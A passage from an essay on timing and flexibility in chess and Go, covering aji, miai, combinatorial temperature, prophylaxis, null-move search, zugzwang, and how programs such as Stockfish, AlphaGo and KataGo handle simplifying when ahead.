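- **Advance.** White pushes the pawn to e5, which closes the centre. According to Exeter Chess Club's *The French Defence for Beginners I*, White then aims to push the f-pawn to f5, while Black attacks the base of White's pawn chain at d4 by advancing the c-pawn.
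- **Wait.** White defends the e4 pawn with a knight. White can still capture or advance next move, but Black can also capture on e4 first.

Waiting still commits White to something. A knight on c3 blocks the c-pawn, so White can't use that pawn to support d4. A knight on d2 leaves the c-pawn free but blocks the bishop on c1.

Waiting can also gain a move. In the Queen's Gambit Declined, White's pawn on c4 attacks Black's pawn on d5. If Black captures on c4 at once, White's bishop can recapture from f1. If Black waits until the bishop has gone to d3, the bishop needs a second move to recapture. White may therefore look for other useful moves before moving the bishop.

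### The value of waiting

Suppose one of two follow-ups will prove worth 10 points and the other nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Choosing now earns 5 points on average. If the player waits until the answer is clear, the average is

10(1 − q)

where q is the chance that the opponent removes both follow-ups in the meantime. Waiting is therefore right only when q is below one half. An opponent who can see which follow-up is good need only remove that one, so q should include that possibility too.

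The calculation also assumes that waiting reveals the right choice for certain and costs nothing. If the player will choose correctly with probability r, and waiting costs c points, the average becomes 10r(1 − q) − c. Waiting is then right only when q is below 1 − (5 + c)/(10r):

| Chance of choosing correctly later | Cost of waiting | Waiting is right if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
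| 80% | 0 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 2 | 30% |
| 80% | 2 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0 | Never |

In the last row, the player learns nothing by waiting, so keeping both options open is worthless, however safe they are.

### Aji and forcing moves

Go players use the word "aji" for the latent possibilities left in a position. A stone that looks captured may still help its owner cut through a wall later, or a group may have a weakness that matters only after a fight starts nearby. Go Magic, a teaching site, distinguishes good aji, which gives a player threats to use later, from bad aji, which comes from weaknesses in the player's own groups.

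A forcing move makes a threat that the opponent has to answer. It often uses up aji, because a player can't make the same threat twice. For example, Black may play next to a gap between two white stones and threaten to cut them apart. White fills the gap, connecting the stones so that Black can no longer cut them. Go Magic's *Aji Keshi* gives this exchange, when played unnecessarily, as an example of aji-keshi, a move that destroys a player's own aji.

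Go players reserve the word kikashi for forcing moves that gain something without destroying aji, according to a contributor to the forum discussion *Theory question*. A player who forces too early loses choices, according to another passage there, but if the player waits too long, the opponent may answer differently.

KataGo's score estimates can show how many points a player loses by making an exchange early. In the Go forum discussion *About aji-keshi*, kvasir (2022) took a position from a professional game in which Black would normally strengthen a weak group by extending along the lower side. If Black first blocked on the second line and White replied by securing the capture of two black stones, KataGo's estimate for Black fell by almost two points. After a longer search, the loss was still about 1.6 points.

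The players first thought the exchange damaged Black's chance of making the group safe. kvasir later concluded that it removed a possible ko, a position where the players could recapture each other's stones forever if the rules allowed it. Before recapturing, a player must play elsewhere, usually making a threat. To test this explanation, kvasir filled the white eye involved in the ko with a white stone, and KataGo's estimate then hardly depended on whether Black had blocked first. This is good evidence about why the exchange was bad, but only in that one position.

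### Miai

Two points are miai if a player can take either one after the opponent takes the other. Suppose a black group needs one more eye, an enclosed space that helps protect it from capture, and Black can make that eye at either of two points. White can take only one of them per turn, so the group is already safe. The chance q is zero, and Black can play elsewhere.

Black can save the group without playing either miai point yet, because if White takes one, Black can take the other. If the best move elsewhere gains eight points, playing a miai point now gives up that gain. Go Magic's *Miai* also recommends leaving such points unplayed to stay flexible.

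The two points need not be worth the same. A contributor to Sensei's Library's *Forum for Miai* prefers to define miai by the player's certainty of getting one of the two, because points that both save a group may differ in other ways. One may gain an extra point of territory or leave the opponent fewer threats. It can then make sense to leave both open until one becomes clearly better.

Miai can fail if White's first move also threatens something else. If it threatens to capture a second black group, Black has to choose which group to save. White may also use one of the points as a threat in a ko, and Black may decide that winning the ko is worth more than the group.

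### How temperature orders commitments

In combinatorial game theory, the temperature of a region measures how much a player gains by moving there now. The notation {2 | −1} describes a region where Black will be two points ahead if Black moves there, and White one point ahead if White does. If each move carries a penalty of t points, Black's move gives 2 − t and White's gives −1 + t. These are equal when t is 1.5, and at any higher penalty neither player gains by moving. The region's temperature is therefore 1.5, and its average value is 0.5 points in Black's favour. *Degrees are Useless in SNORT When Measuring Temperature* (2024) graphs this calculation for {2 | −1} and for more complicated positions.

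Go players reached much the same measure through practice. *Go endgame values with area counting* (2025) describes deiri counting, in which a player compares the local result when Black goes first with the result when White does. For {2 | −1} the difference is 3 points. The two results are one black move and one white move apart, so each move is worth half the difference, or 1.5 points, which Go players call the miai value.

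Suppose three separate regions remain:

| Region | Result if Black moves there | Result if White moves there | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black +10 | White +10 | 10 |
| B | Black +6 | White +2 | 4 |
| C | Black +1 | White +1 | 1 |

If Black plays in A, White takes B and Black takes C, and Black wins by 10 − 2 + 1 = 9 points. If Black starts in B, White takes A, and Black loses by three points even after taking C. Delaying A therefore makes Black's result 12 points worse, while leaving C until last does no harm. *Mathematical Go* (2012), which uses {10 | −10} as its own example, gives the general rule as playing first in the region with the highest temperature. It also objects that combinatorial game theory usually assumes that the last player to move wins, whereas Go depends on the score, so the theory can't by itself prove that moves that gain points are good.

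Temperature also explains why a forcing move can come too early or too late. Suppose White can close off a fourth region, D, and leave nothing there. If Black moves first in D, Black threatens to gain 20 points, but White can hold the gain to two by answering. Once Black has made the threat, the region is {20 | 2}, with a temperature of 9. Black's best timing depends on what the best move elsewhere gains:

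- **More than 9 points.** Black is too early. White can ignore the threat and take the bigger move.
- **Between 2 and 9 points.** White should answer a threat but has no reason to play in D first. Black can force now or later and get the same two points.
- **Less than 2 points.** Black may be too late, because White now does best to close off D.

In the middle case, Black loses nothing by waiting and may keep some useful aji or a ko threat. This is the best argument for the teachers' advice to hold back forcing moves, but it depends on Black noticing when moves elsewhere have become small enough for White to play here first.

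A player sometimes does better by playing outside the hottest region first. Suppose only D and a simple region {3 | −3} remain. D has a temperature of 2 before anybody moves there, and the simple region has a temperature of 3. If Black takes the simple region first, White closes off D and Black wins by three points. Black wins by five points by forcing in D first, because White answers there and Black then takes the simple region.

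*Temperatures of Robin Hood* (2025) proves that in a mathematical game called Robin Hood, the only winning move can be in the coolest region. Temperatures are also hard to calculate exactly, as *Bounding Game Temperature Using Confusion Intervals* (2019) points out, although programs often use them to find promising moves. Temperature works best late in a Go game, when safe stones separate the regions. Earlier, a move in one corner can change the value of a wall in the next corner, so the regions don't have independent temperatures.

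### Suba's case for elastic positions

The best-known argument for delay in chess comes from the Romanian grandmaster Mihai Suba. The Washington Times (2025) calls his 1991 book *Dynamic Chess Strategy* massively influential. In the later New in Chess edition, Suba recommends elasticity as one of the main criteria for choosing the order of opening moves. He accepts taking an extra move to put a bishop on a long diagonal because he thinks its greater potential there makes up for the lost time.

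Suba also argued that Black, moving second, has an information advantage because Black always sees White's move before choosing. The Hedgehog, an opening system he often played, uses this advantage. Black keeps most of the pawns on the third row from Black's side and waits for a good moment to advance the b- or d-pawn. White has to guard against both advances. At the 1982 Olympiad, Polugaevsky, playing White against Ftáčnik, moved a knight away from f3 and back while Ftáčnik prepared. Ftáčnik advanced the d-pawn on move 19 and won ten moves later.

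A few attractive wins are weak evidence for a general rule, since a player who writes about a strategy will tend to choose games in which it worked. *Just Like Riding a Bike*, Dowd's review of the book, discusses one of Suba's games from 1979. Suba kept his knights near the edge of the board until White fell into a trap, but he judged that White's best move would have left Black slightly worse. He also calls the potential in his theory "immeasurable", which makes it difficult to test.

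### Three costs of waiting

A waiting move uses up a turn. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who had programs play from altered starting positions, put White's first-move advantage at about 0.2 of a pawn. Giving up a turn at the start would hand that advantage to Black, a change of about 0.4 of a pawn. The position has to gain a good deal of potential to make up for that. Suba was less worried about lost turns. When an opponent complained that Suba had reached a familiar formation a move behind, Suba asked whether an extra move matters much to a side that has little space and no healthy way to open the position.

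The opponent may also settle the position first. In 1982, Suba advanced his b-pawn against Aleksander Sznapik without enough preparation. Sznapik exchanged a pair of pawns and, on his next move, pushed his e-pawn to e4. According to Suba, this freed Black's bishop, opened the e-file, left White with a weak pawn and shifted the balance completely in Black's favour. Suba won only after Sznapik also made mistakes. Judging by the lesson title "Play It Before It's Too Late", from the same course as Go Magic's *When a Forcing Move Is the Only Way*, Go teachers don't recommend holding back every forcing move either.

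Leaving tension unresolved also gives a player more to calculate. If it raises the number of legal moves per turn from a typical 30 to 35, a complete six-ply search has to examine about 2.5 times as many final positions, since (35/30)^6 ≈ 2.5. A fast program can handle the extra work more easily than a person with two minutes left. A person may therefore do well to simplify even when a program would rate the tense position slightly higher.

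### What strong programs do

Cerioli, Lee and Servedio (2025) made the most systematic measurement in *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess*. They compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero. For each position, they drew a network whose links show attacks on pieces, defence of attacked pieces and control of empty squares that an enemy piece could enter. They measured tension as the network's largest eigenvalue. A later study by some of the same researchers used the same kind of number for Go.

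In a typical game, tension rose until about ply 30 and stayed high until about ply 60. It peaked higher in the human games but stayed high for longer in the programs' games. Other comparisons suggest that the ability to calculate matters. Total tension up to ply 150 rose roughly in line with human players' ratings and was higher in slow games than in fast ones. In games between copies of Stockfish, it rose as the copies searched deeper.

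These results fit the idea that stronger players can safely delay commitments, but other explanations are possible. The programs kept more pieces on the board, which by itself tends to raise the measure, and the human games had more tension per piece. Computer tournaments also often start from openings the organisers choose, so the two sets of games may differ before the programs make any decision. The measure counts all contact between pieces, so it doesn't show how long either side left pawn exchanges unresolved.

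The study is also poor evidence that delay wins games. Stockfish's scores for decisive and drawn games began to diverge before tension peaked. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that tension falls because the result is taking shape, not the reverse. They also generated a game in which both sides always chose a move that maximised tension. The position made no strategic sense, and the game stopped making progress after ply 52. Turing's laundry objection therefore applies to tension as well as to mobility.

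Most of the evidence about forcing moves in Go is commentary. Strong programs sometimes play exchanges that teachers would call premature. AlphaGo, for example, played an exchange that strengthened White's position, and Igo Hatsuyôron 120's *Timing of the Guzumi Without Harry's Hasami-Tsuke Sequence* (2022), an analysis of a famous Go problem, notes that KataGo tends to insert a forcing exchange in one line. But in kvasir's position, KataGo's estimate matched the teachers' advice. The programs may evaluate exchanges case by case, and a few examples can't show whether they play forcing moves earlier than professionals on average.

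No one appears to have systematically counted how early Go programs play forcing exchanges, or measured how many points early exchanges lose. There is little commentary on the subject either, and a contributor to the forum discussion *Timing* could not recall any books or articles about timing in Go. A researcher could collect forcing exchanges from professional games and have KataGo estimate the score with each exchange played at once, 20 moves later and not at all. Comparing the estimates over thousands of positions would show when waiting gains points and when the opponent usually plays there first.

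## What is gained by taking options away from the opponent?

When one player's gain is the other's loss, removing a good move from the opponent can help as much as finding an equally good one of your own. It helps most when the opponent is running out of good moves, because he may then have to damage his own position. But restricting an opponent usually takes time, and even with few moves left he may still have enough good ones.

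### Own moves and the opponent's moves

In Shannon's formula, one more move for White and one fewer for Black each add a tenth of a pawn to White's score. Under minimax, the effect depends on which move is added or removed. Suppose Black has three replies to a white move, leading to scores of +3, +2 and −1 for White. Black will choose −1. If White can prevent that reply, the value rises to +2, but preventing either of the others changes nothing. Similarly, a new move helps White only if it is better than the best one he already has. A player who already has a winning plan gains little from a second, but may gain a lot by removing the opponent's only defence.

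If a program scores mobility by ratio, as Rosenbloom's Othello program Iago roughly did, the two changes are no longer equal:

| Own moves | Opponent's moves | Iago's score | With one more own move | With one fewer opposing move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 375 | 411 | 466 |
| 4 | 10 | −375 | −294 | −333 |

Restricting the opponent is therefore worth more to the player who has more moves, and gaining moves is worth more to the player who has fewer.

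There is little evidence from real games about whether restricting the opponent matters more than keeping one's own options open. Slater combined both players' move counts into a single number, so his results can't separate the two effects. Samuel's weights from master checkers games come closer to separating them. In the last phase of the game, the opponent's safe squares seem to have had a large weight, while the player's own safe moves were not among the 19 largest weights. This suggests that restricting the opponent mattered more, but a checkers player who runs out of moves loses, so the result may not apply to chess.

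### Prophylaxis

In chess, prophylaxis means making a move chiefly to prevent the opponent's plan. Aron Nimzowitsch made it one of the main principles of his teaching in *My System* (1925). The chess writers Müller and Markgraf (2012) quote his definition as "taking precautionary measures to render positional harmful options harmless". His methods included overprotection, which is guarding an important square more heavily than it seems to need, and "mysterious rook moves", which put a rook on a closed file so that the opponent will regret opening it.

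Nimzowitsch's rival Siegbert Tarrasch valued mobility above all and, according to TheArticle's *Tarrasch versus Nimzowitsch*, was the leading advocate of "freeing" moves. The two men disagreed about style, but their advice is compatible, because if a freeing move would help a cramped player a lot, his opponent has good reason to prevent it.

In a foreword to Nimzowitsch's book, the grandmaster Artur Yusupov writes that the later world champions Petrosian and Karpov perfected prophylaxis, or preventing the opponent's plans. He is also convinced that many of Kasparov's later decisions were purely prophylactic. Yusupov's trainer, Mark Dvoretsky, taught players to make a habit of asking, before choosing a move, what the opponent wants to do and would play if it were his turn.

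### A rook in front of a pawn

A position from Nimzowitsch's 1924 game against A. Nilsson shows how much a player can gain by taking options away from the opponent. White, to move, has his king on f2, rooks on a1 and a2, and pawns on b4, c5, d4, e3, g2 and h2. Black has his king on d7, rooks on a7 and a8, and pawns on a6, b5, d5, e4, g7 and h7.

Nimzowitsch wanted to move his king to g3 and a rook to f1, then push his h-pawn to h6. Black's g-pawn would have to capture, advance or be lost. In each case, no black pawn would guard f6, so White's rook could enter there.

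Suppose White starts at once:

1. White plays his king to g3, Black makes a quiet move, and White plays his rook from a1 to f1.
2. Only one white rook is left on the a-file, so Black can push his pawn from a6 to a5.
3. White's b-pawn captures it, a black rook recaptures, and the players exchange a pair of rooks.
4. Black's last rook now controls the a-file, and no white pawn can stop his b-pawn from advancing.

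White may still stand better, but Black has counterplay. Nimzowitsch avoided this by moving his rook from a2 to a5 before he turned to the f-file. The rook, protected by White's b-pawn, blocks Black's pawn on a6. Black has to keep a rook guarding that pawn, while White's other rook is free to leave.

A count of legal moves greatly understates this improvement. White's rooks have a total of 15 moves before and after the rook goes to a5, and Black loses only one move, the pawn advance. The change would therefore be worth a tenth of a pawn in Shannon's formula, although White has prevented Black's main freeing move.

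### Sealing in and solid moves in Go

Go players restrict an opponent by sealing in a group. Suppose a white group can survive either by running into the centre or by making two eyes at the edge. These options are miai, so White can leave the group alone. Once Black blocks the way to the centre, White must make the eyes or risk losing the group. If White makes them, Black has gained an outside stone and can play elsewhere. Black's block removes one of the group's two ways to survive while hardly changing White's number of legal moves.

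A player can also use a move to remove the opponent's aji. Suppose Black has trapped two white stones that could still help White cut through a wall later. Capturing them completely is solid but slow, and Go players call such a proper, solid move honte. If the capture gains two points immediately and a move elsewhere would gain eight, Black gives up six points by capturing. Black would lose 15 points to the cut, so the capture is worthwhile only if White would otherwise have more than a 40% chance of making the cut work.

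### Letting the opponent move twice

Many chess programs use a version of Dvoretsky's question called null-move search. The program skips its own turn and calculates what the opponent could do with two moves in a row. Suppose it is examining a position with White to move, and has already found that Black can hold White to +1 by playing differently earlier:

1. White passes, and Black moves again.
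2. The program searches the result less deeply than usual.
3. If White still scores at least +1, one of his real moves should do at least as well. Black has no reason to allow this position, so the program stops examining it.
4. If White's score falls to −8, the extra move has revealed a serious threat, such as the capture of White's queen. The program then searches White's real moves normally.

The program never passes when its king is in check, because the opponent could then capture the king. It also doesn't pass twice in a row.

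David-Tabibi and Netanyahu (2008), in *Verified Null-Move Pruning*, measured the savings on 138 tactical problems with a ten-ply search. They varied how many extra plies the program cut from the search after a pass:

| Extra plies cut | Positions searched | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 billion | 71 |
| 2 | 1.9 billion | 66 |
| 3 | 0.9 billion | 65 |
| 3, with verification | 1.4 billion | 71 |

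With verification, the program checks the result of the pass by also searching the real moves, one ply less deeply than usual. This catches threats that develop too slowly for the shallow search. On 434 problems with a forced mate in four moves, a program that cut three plies found 379 of the mates without verification and 431 with it. The version with verification also scored 68.5 points in 100 games against a standard version.

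These savings are possible because an extra turn nearly always helps in chess. When it doesn't, the method can give a completely wrong answer.

### Zugzwang

In zugzwang, a player has legal moves but would rather make none. The mathematician Noam Elkies gives a basic example in *Endgame Explorations 4*. White has a king on e6 and a pawn on f7, and Black has only a king on f8.

- **Black to move.** His only legal move is to g7. White's king goes to e7, the pawn promotes and White wins.
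- **White to move.** He has six legal moves, but none wins. Moving the king to f6 leaves Black stalemated, and every other move lets Black capture the pawn.

White has six moves to Black's one in both cases, so counting moves cannot show whether White is winning. Null-move search also fails when it is White's turn. If White passes, Black must move to g7 and loses, so the program scores a drawn position as a win.

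This is a mutual zugzwang, because neither player wants to move. With another white pawn on f4, only Black suffers from having to move, because White can push that pawn to f5 and leave Black to move. White then wins whoever starts. If the extra pawn is already on f5, White has no useful waiting move and the zugzwang is mutual again.

Zugzwang can also occur with more pieces on the board. In a 1959 game, Bobby Fischer moved his bishop to b3 against Héctor Rossetto. He already had a rook on b7 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Rossetto had a king on g7, a rook on c8, a knight on f8 and four pawns. He had more than ten legal moves, but every piece was tied down:

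- If the king moves, White's rook goes to b8 and wins the knight.
- If the rook leaves the c-file, the c-pawn promotes with check and White soon wins the rook as well. If the rook captures the pawn, White's rook captures it.
- If the knight moves, White's bishop goes to e6 and wins the rook.

That left only pawn moves. Rossetto pushed his a-pawn, and Fischer blocked it with his own. Rossetto moved his h-pawn one square, and Fischer did the same. Rossetto then advanced his g-pawn, and Fischer stopped it with his g-pawn. Rossetto captured that pawn, Fischer recaptured, and Rossetto resigned with almost no safe moves left.

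Bleicher and Haworth (2010), in *6-man Chess and Zugzwangs*, searched computer tables that give the correct result for endings with six pieces, including the kings. They found 906,952 zugzwangs in which having to move changes the result. In nearly all of them, it turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. In 2,833, whichever player has to move loses. The tables cover billions of positions, so zugzwang is rare even in these endings. It is about four times as common when there is at least one pawn. Knights also make it more common because they change square colour on every move and so can't waste a turn to make the opponent move instead.

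These counts understate how much endings depend on the rule that players must move. Elkies points out that even a king and rook could not beat a lone king if the weaker side could pass. In Othello, the same rule often forces players to give up corners, and Plaat notes that programs either do without null-move search or use it differently.

David-Tabibi and Netanyahu's verification detects most zugzwangs in chess. If passing scores well enough to end the search but no legal move does, the program treats the position as zugzwang and searches it again at full depth. Their problem sets left out positions where either side had only a king and pawns, so their results show little of this benefit.

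### If chess players could pass

Shannon proved that White could at least draw from the starting position if the rules allowed passing:

1. If White has a winning move, he plays it.
2. If he has none, he passes.
3. Black now faces the mirror image of the position White faced, so Black has no winning move either.
4. Black can therefore do no better than draw.

The proof does not identify a good first move, and it fails under the real rules because White cannot pass. The starting position could be a zugzwang that White loses. That is very unlikely, since White does better than Black in practice, but nobody has disproved it.

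Passing is legal in Go, so the same argument shows that Black, who moves first, can at least draw if White receives no extra points for moving second. Passing also matters when two opposing groups share their last empty points so that whoever plays there lets the other capture. This would be mutual zugzwang in chess, where players must move. In Go, both players can leave the points empty and both groups survive, a situation called seki.

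A chess player can win by leaving the opponent only harmful moves. In Go, the opponent can't be forced to make a harmful move, so sealing in a group helps only if the group dies, the opponent has to spend moves saving it, or the opponent ends up with less elsewhere on the board.

### When restriction is a mistake

A preventive move uses a turn, and the opponent may have another plan. Suppose White can improve his position by 0.5 of a pawn, but Black's best plan then gains 0.8, leaving White 0.3 worse off. If White instead prevents that plan and gains nothing himself, Black turns to his second-best plan. Prevention is better if the second plan gains 0.2, because White then loses only 0.2, but worse if it gains 0.4. A player asking Dvoretsky's question should therefore also ask what the opponent will do if his first plan fails.

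Lichess warns that players can overdo prophylaxis. A player who sees threats everywhere may pull all his pieces back around his king while the opponent takes space and opens lines. A cramped opponent may also defend successfully. If he can move his king back and forth between two safe squares and the attacker cannot break in, he can draw.

Taking away the opponent's last move can throw away a win. In Elkies's position with the extra pawn on f4, White wins by pushing it to f5, which leaves Black with one legal move. If White instead moves the king to f6, Black has no legal moves and the game is a draw by stalemate.

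## When should a player trade flexibility for a secure gain?

A player should usually trade flexibility for a secure gain when the flexibility is about to disappear, or when the player is ahead and the gain makes a loss much less likely. Go programs that aim only to win often settle for a smaller lead, sometimes when they don't need to. The choice is less clear in chess because exchanging pieces can turn a win into a draw. Stockfish became slightly stronger when its developers discouraged it from exchanging pieces while ahead.

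### Advantages that fade

An extra pawn is a static advantage, meaning it lasts. A lead in development is a dynamic advantage, which fades unless the player uses it, because the opponent will soon bring out the rest of his pieces.

Chess players usually credit Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official world champion, with the rule that a player must use an advantage. In the chess historian David Hooper's summary of Steinitz's theory, reproduced in Exeter Chess Club's *The Theory of Steinitz*, the game starts in balance and a player can gain an advantage only through the opponent's mistakes. A player should not attack before gaining an advantage, but must then attack or lose it. Hooper could not find this last point in Steinitz's own writings. It seems to come from Emanuel Lasker, the next champion, who called attacking "not only a right, but also a duty". However, Exeter Chess Club's *Lessons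 from Lasker* attributes a similar sentence to Steinitz, so it is uncertain who said it first.

The rule is too strong for static advantages, since an extra pawn does not disappear if its owner waits. A player with a dynamic advantage can also exchange it for something else instead of attacking, as Capablanca described in *A Lecture by Capablanca (1932)*. He thought White's only advantage from moving first was the initiative, and that White should not give it up without compensation, though a pawn could be enough.

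### From a lead in development to a won ending

At the Paris Opera in 1858, Paul Morphy had the chance to make such an exchange against the Duke of Brunswick and Count Isouard, who played Black together. After seven moves, the position was:

- **White:** king e1, queen b3, rooks a1 and h1, bishops c1 and c4, knight b1, pawns a2, b2, c2, e4, f2, g2 and h2.
- **Black:** king e8, queen e7, rooks a8 and h8, bishop f8, knights b8 and f6, pawns a7, b7, c7, e5, f7, g7 and h7.

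Material is level and it is White's turn. White can castle immediately. Black must first move his knight from b8 to castle on the queen's side, or spend at least two moves getting his bishop out of the way on the king's side. White can turn this lead into a won ending in three steps:

1. **Take a pawn.** White's queen captures on b7 and attacks a rook. Black saves it with a queen check on b4, which forces an exchange of queens. White is a pawn ahead but has given up his attack on the king, and Black can now castle.
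2. **Exchange the other pieces.** White gives up the chance of a quick win, and Black loses the pieces he needs for a counterattack.
3. **Give up the extra pawn.** Suppose White now has his king on d5 and pawns on c5, e4, f3, g3 and h4, against a king on d7 and pawns on e5, f6, g6 and h5. White pushes his c-pawn to c6 with check. If Black's king goes to c7 to attack it, White's king goes to e6. Black takes the pawn, but White takes the pawns on f6, g6 and h5 and wins easily.

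The first step removes nearly all of White's lead in mobility. Before it, White has 44 legal moves and Black would have 29 if it were his turn. Suppose after the queens are traded, White attacks Black's bishop with a pawn on c3 and the bishop retreats to c5. White then has 33 moves to Black's 32. In Shannon's formula, White loses 1.4 pawns' worth of mobility but gains one pawn in material and another for Black's two newly isolated pawns, so his score rises from 1.5 to 2.1. A program that counted only mobility would not take the pawn.

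Morphy left it alone too. He brought out his knight instead, then sacrificed his queen and gave checkmate on move 17. A sacrifice for activity reverses the trade by giving up material for a dynamic advantage. Morphy still followed Lasker's rule, because he used his lead before Black had castled.

Whether to attack or take the pawn depends on how likely the attack is to work. Suppose taking the pawn leads to an ending worth 0.8 of a point on average, while a successful attack wins the full point and a failed one leaves White with an average of 0.5. The attack is then better only if it works more than 60% of the time. If a quiet move would let Black castle and reduce the attack's chance of success from 70% to 50%, White should attack at once.

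A player who is ahead can also exchange too much. In Elkies's ending with a king and pawn against a king, White is a pawn ahead, but the game is a draw if it is his turn to move. The player who is ahead therefore usually does better to exchange pieces and keep some pawns.

### Why leaders simplify

In a game decided by points, such as Go, suppose the final margin follows a normal distribution around the player's expected lead. The chance of winning is

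P(win) = Φ(expected lead / standard deviation)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The standard deviation measures how much could still change.

| Expected lead | Standard deviation of 15 points | Standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points ahead | 75% | 98% |
| Level | 50% | 50% |
| 10 points behind | 25% | 2% |

Simplifying can therefore raise the leader's chance of winning from 75% to 98% without adding to the lead. With a standard deviation of 5, a lead of 3.3 points wins 75% of the time, so the leader could give up as many as 6.7 points to simplify the position and be no worse off. For the same reason, the player who is behind should keep the game complicated.

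This assumes that complications leave the expected lead unchanged. A stronger player may expect to gain from them, but with a standard deviation of 15 points, his expected lead would have to grow from 10 points to 30 to give him the same 98% chance of winning.

Wu notes that strong players in many strategy games choose "simple" local moves when winning and look for complications when losing. A network needs information from the whole board to do this, and KataGo gets some of it through global pooling, which feeds averages and maximums over the board back into the calculation. Without global pooling, a version trained for about two days reached 1153 Elo instead of 1329. Knowing when to simplify can't explain all of that difference, because Go also has tactics, such as ko, that link distant parts of the board.

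### Draws make chess different

The calculation leaves out draws. A Go player who receives 7.5 extra points can't draw, but a chess player with a small advantage often does. In September 2026, Stockfish's developers estimated how often a given score leads to a win, using 109 million positions from about two million games between nearly equal versions of the program. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a page from the testing site NCM, gives the numbers for what amounts to this formula:

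P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((a − v)/b))

Here v is Stockfish's internal score, a is the score at which a player wins half the time, and b sets how quickly the chance of winning changes with v. Both a and b depend on the material left. The starting position has 78 points of material, counting both sides but not the kings.

| Material left on the board | Score that wins half the time | Chance of winning with a score of 304 |
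|---|---|---|
| 78 | 283 | 57% |
| 58 | 304 | 50% |
| 17 | 344 | 35% |

When the leader doesn't win, he nearly always draws. If he exchanges pieces without raising his score, he therefore wins less often, even though he already had little risk of losing. The comparison is imperfect because a score of 304 may not represent the same advantage in the endgame as in the opening.

These estimates change only the scores Stockfish displays. Since version 15.1, Stockfish has based a displayed score of +1 on the likelihood of winning instead of the value of one pawn.

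An earlier change did affect Stockfish's moves. The program used to multiply its network's score by 1.25 throughout the game. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200927-0624* (2020), a developer replaced this constant with a factor that falls from about 1.5 in the opening to 1.0 when only kings and pawns remain. Suppose an exchange lowers the factor from 1.4 to 1.3 and leaves the network's score at +2. The final score drops from 2.8 to 2.6, so Stockfish avoids the exchange. If Stockfish is behind and the network's score is −2, the final score rises from −2.8 to −2.6, so it makes the exchange. This is the reverse of the advice for a game without draws, and it makes sense because a draw is a good result for the player who is behind.

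In fast test games, the new version won 1,771, lost 1,599 and drew 11,374 against the old one. In slower games, it won 512, lost 393 and drew 8,007. These results correspond to gains of about 4 and 5 Elo points. The true gains may be smaller, because each test ends as soon as the change has done well enough to pass.

A program can encourage exchanges by scoring positions by the ratio of the two sides' material. A player with 39 points against 36 has a ratio of 1.08, which rises to 1.11 if the players exchange queens.

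### Slack moves in Go

When AlphaGo was ahead, it often played slack moves, which give up points that the player could have kept. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as explaining that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning rather than its winning margin.

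Some of these moves make the win safer, because a smaller lead can be more certain, but others gain nothing. With an expected lead of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15, one more point adds about two percentage points to the chance of winning. Near the end of the game, when the standard deviation might be 2, it adds practically nothing. A ten-point win and a half-point win are then equally good for AlphaGo, and small errors in its estimates may decide which it plays for.

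This habit can distort measurements of strength. Andy Okun, who reported from the event where Ke Jie played, writes that professionals raised the problem when DeepMind described AlphaGo's strength in handicap stones. A version given three extra stones may play slowly and let its opponent catch up, so the opponent may look stronger than it is.

AlphaGo also played worse when it fell behind. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf examines the game it lost to Lee Sedol and finds threats, including moves 87 and 161, that Lee could easily refute. A player who is behind needs to complicate the game, but a threat with an obvious answer doesn't do that, and it may lose points or use up aji that could have helped later.

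Programs that rely on random playouts have a similar problem in handicap games. If playout scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, one extra point changes the chance of winning by 2.7 percentage points when the game is level, but by only 0.05 when the program is 42 points ahead. Random variation between playouts then easily hides the difference between a good move and a slack one. Baudiš (2011) tested a remedy called dynamic komi, which adds or subtracts points from the playout results to make the game look closer. In one version for his program Pachi, a six-stone handicap lowers the program's playout scores by 42 points at the start, 21 at move 100 and none from move 200 onwards.

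### Training a program to maximise its score

*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) predicts that rewarding a program for every point would weaken AlphaGo Zero's method. Its search averages the values of many positions, so a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a large chance of winning by half a point.

In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) modified the Go program Leela Zero so that, on a nine-by-nine board, its network predicted the final margin divided by 81, the number of points on the board. A mistake that turns a half-point win into a half-point loss changes this target by only 1/81, although it changes who wins. The modified program trained on 1.4 million self-play games. SAI, a similar program trained to win, was about 1,500 Elo points stronger after a comparable number. At that difference, the modified program would win about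 one game in 5,600 against SAI.

It also lost 14 of 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its margin instead of accepting a narrow win, and overreached. It seemed unwilling to sacrifice a few stones for a better result later. This is good evidence against replacing wins with points, although it comes from one training run on a small board.

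SAI's network learns a curve showing how the chance of winning would change if one side received extra points, so the program can distinguish a narrow win from a large one even though it trains only on wins and losses. *SAI* (2019) reports that human players checked the program's moves and found fewer slack ones than in Leela Zero's play.

KataGo adds a limited reward for points to its main objective. Its search maximises the expected value of

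u = ±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin KataGo currently expects, and b is the width of the board. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards. On a full-size board with c = 0.4, extra points that KataGo is certain to get are worth this much:

| Points above the expected margin | Equivalent increase in the chance of winning |
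|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10 | 6.2 percentage points |
| 30 | 12.8 percentage points |
| 60 | 16.1 percentage points |

The value of extra points levels off, so KataGo gains little by gambling on an enormous win. But it will accept a slightly lower chance of winning for a better score. Wu added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. He reports no match against a version without it, so its effect on strength is unknown.

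### Is a win just another option?

Someone could object that simplifying does preserve the only option that matters, which is winning. A player who raises his chance of winning from 75% to 98% has made that option safer, even if he has fewer moves.

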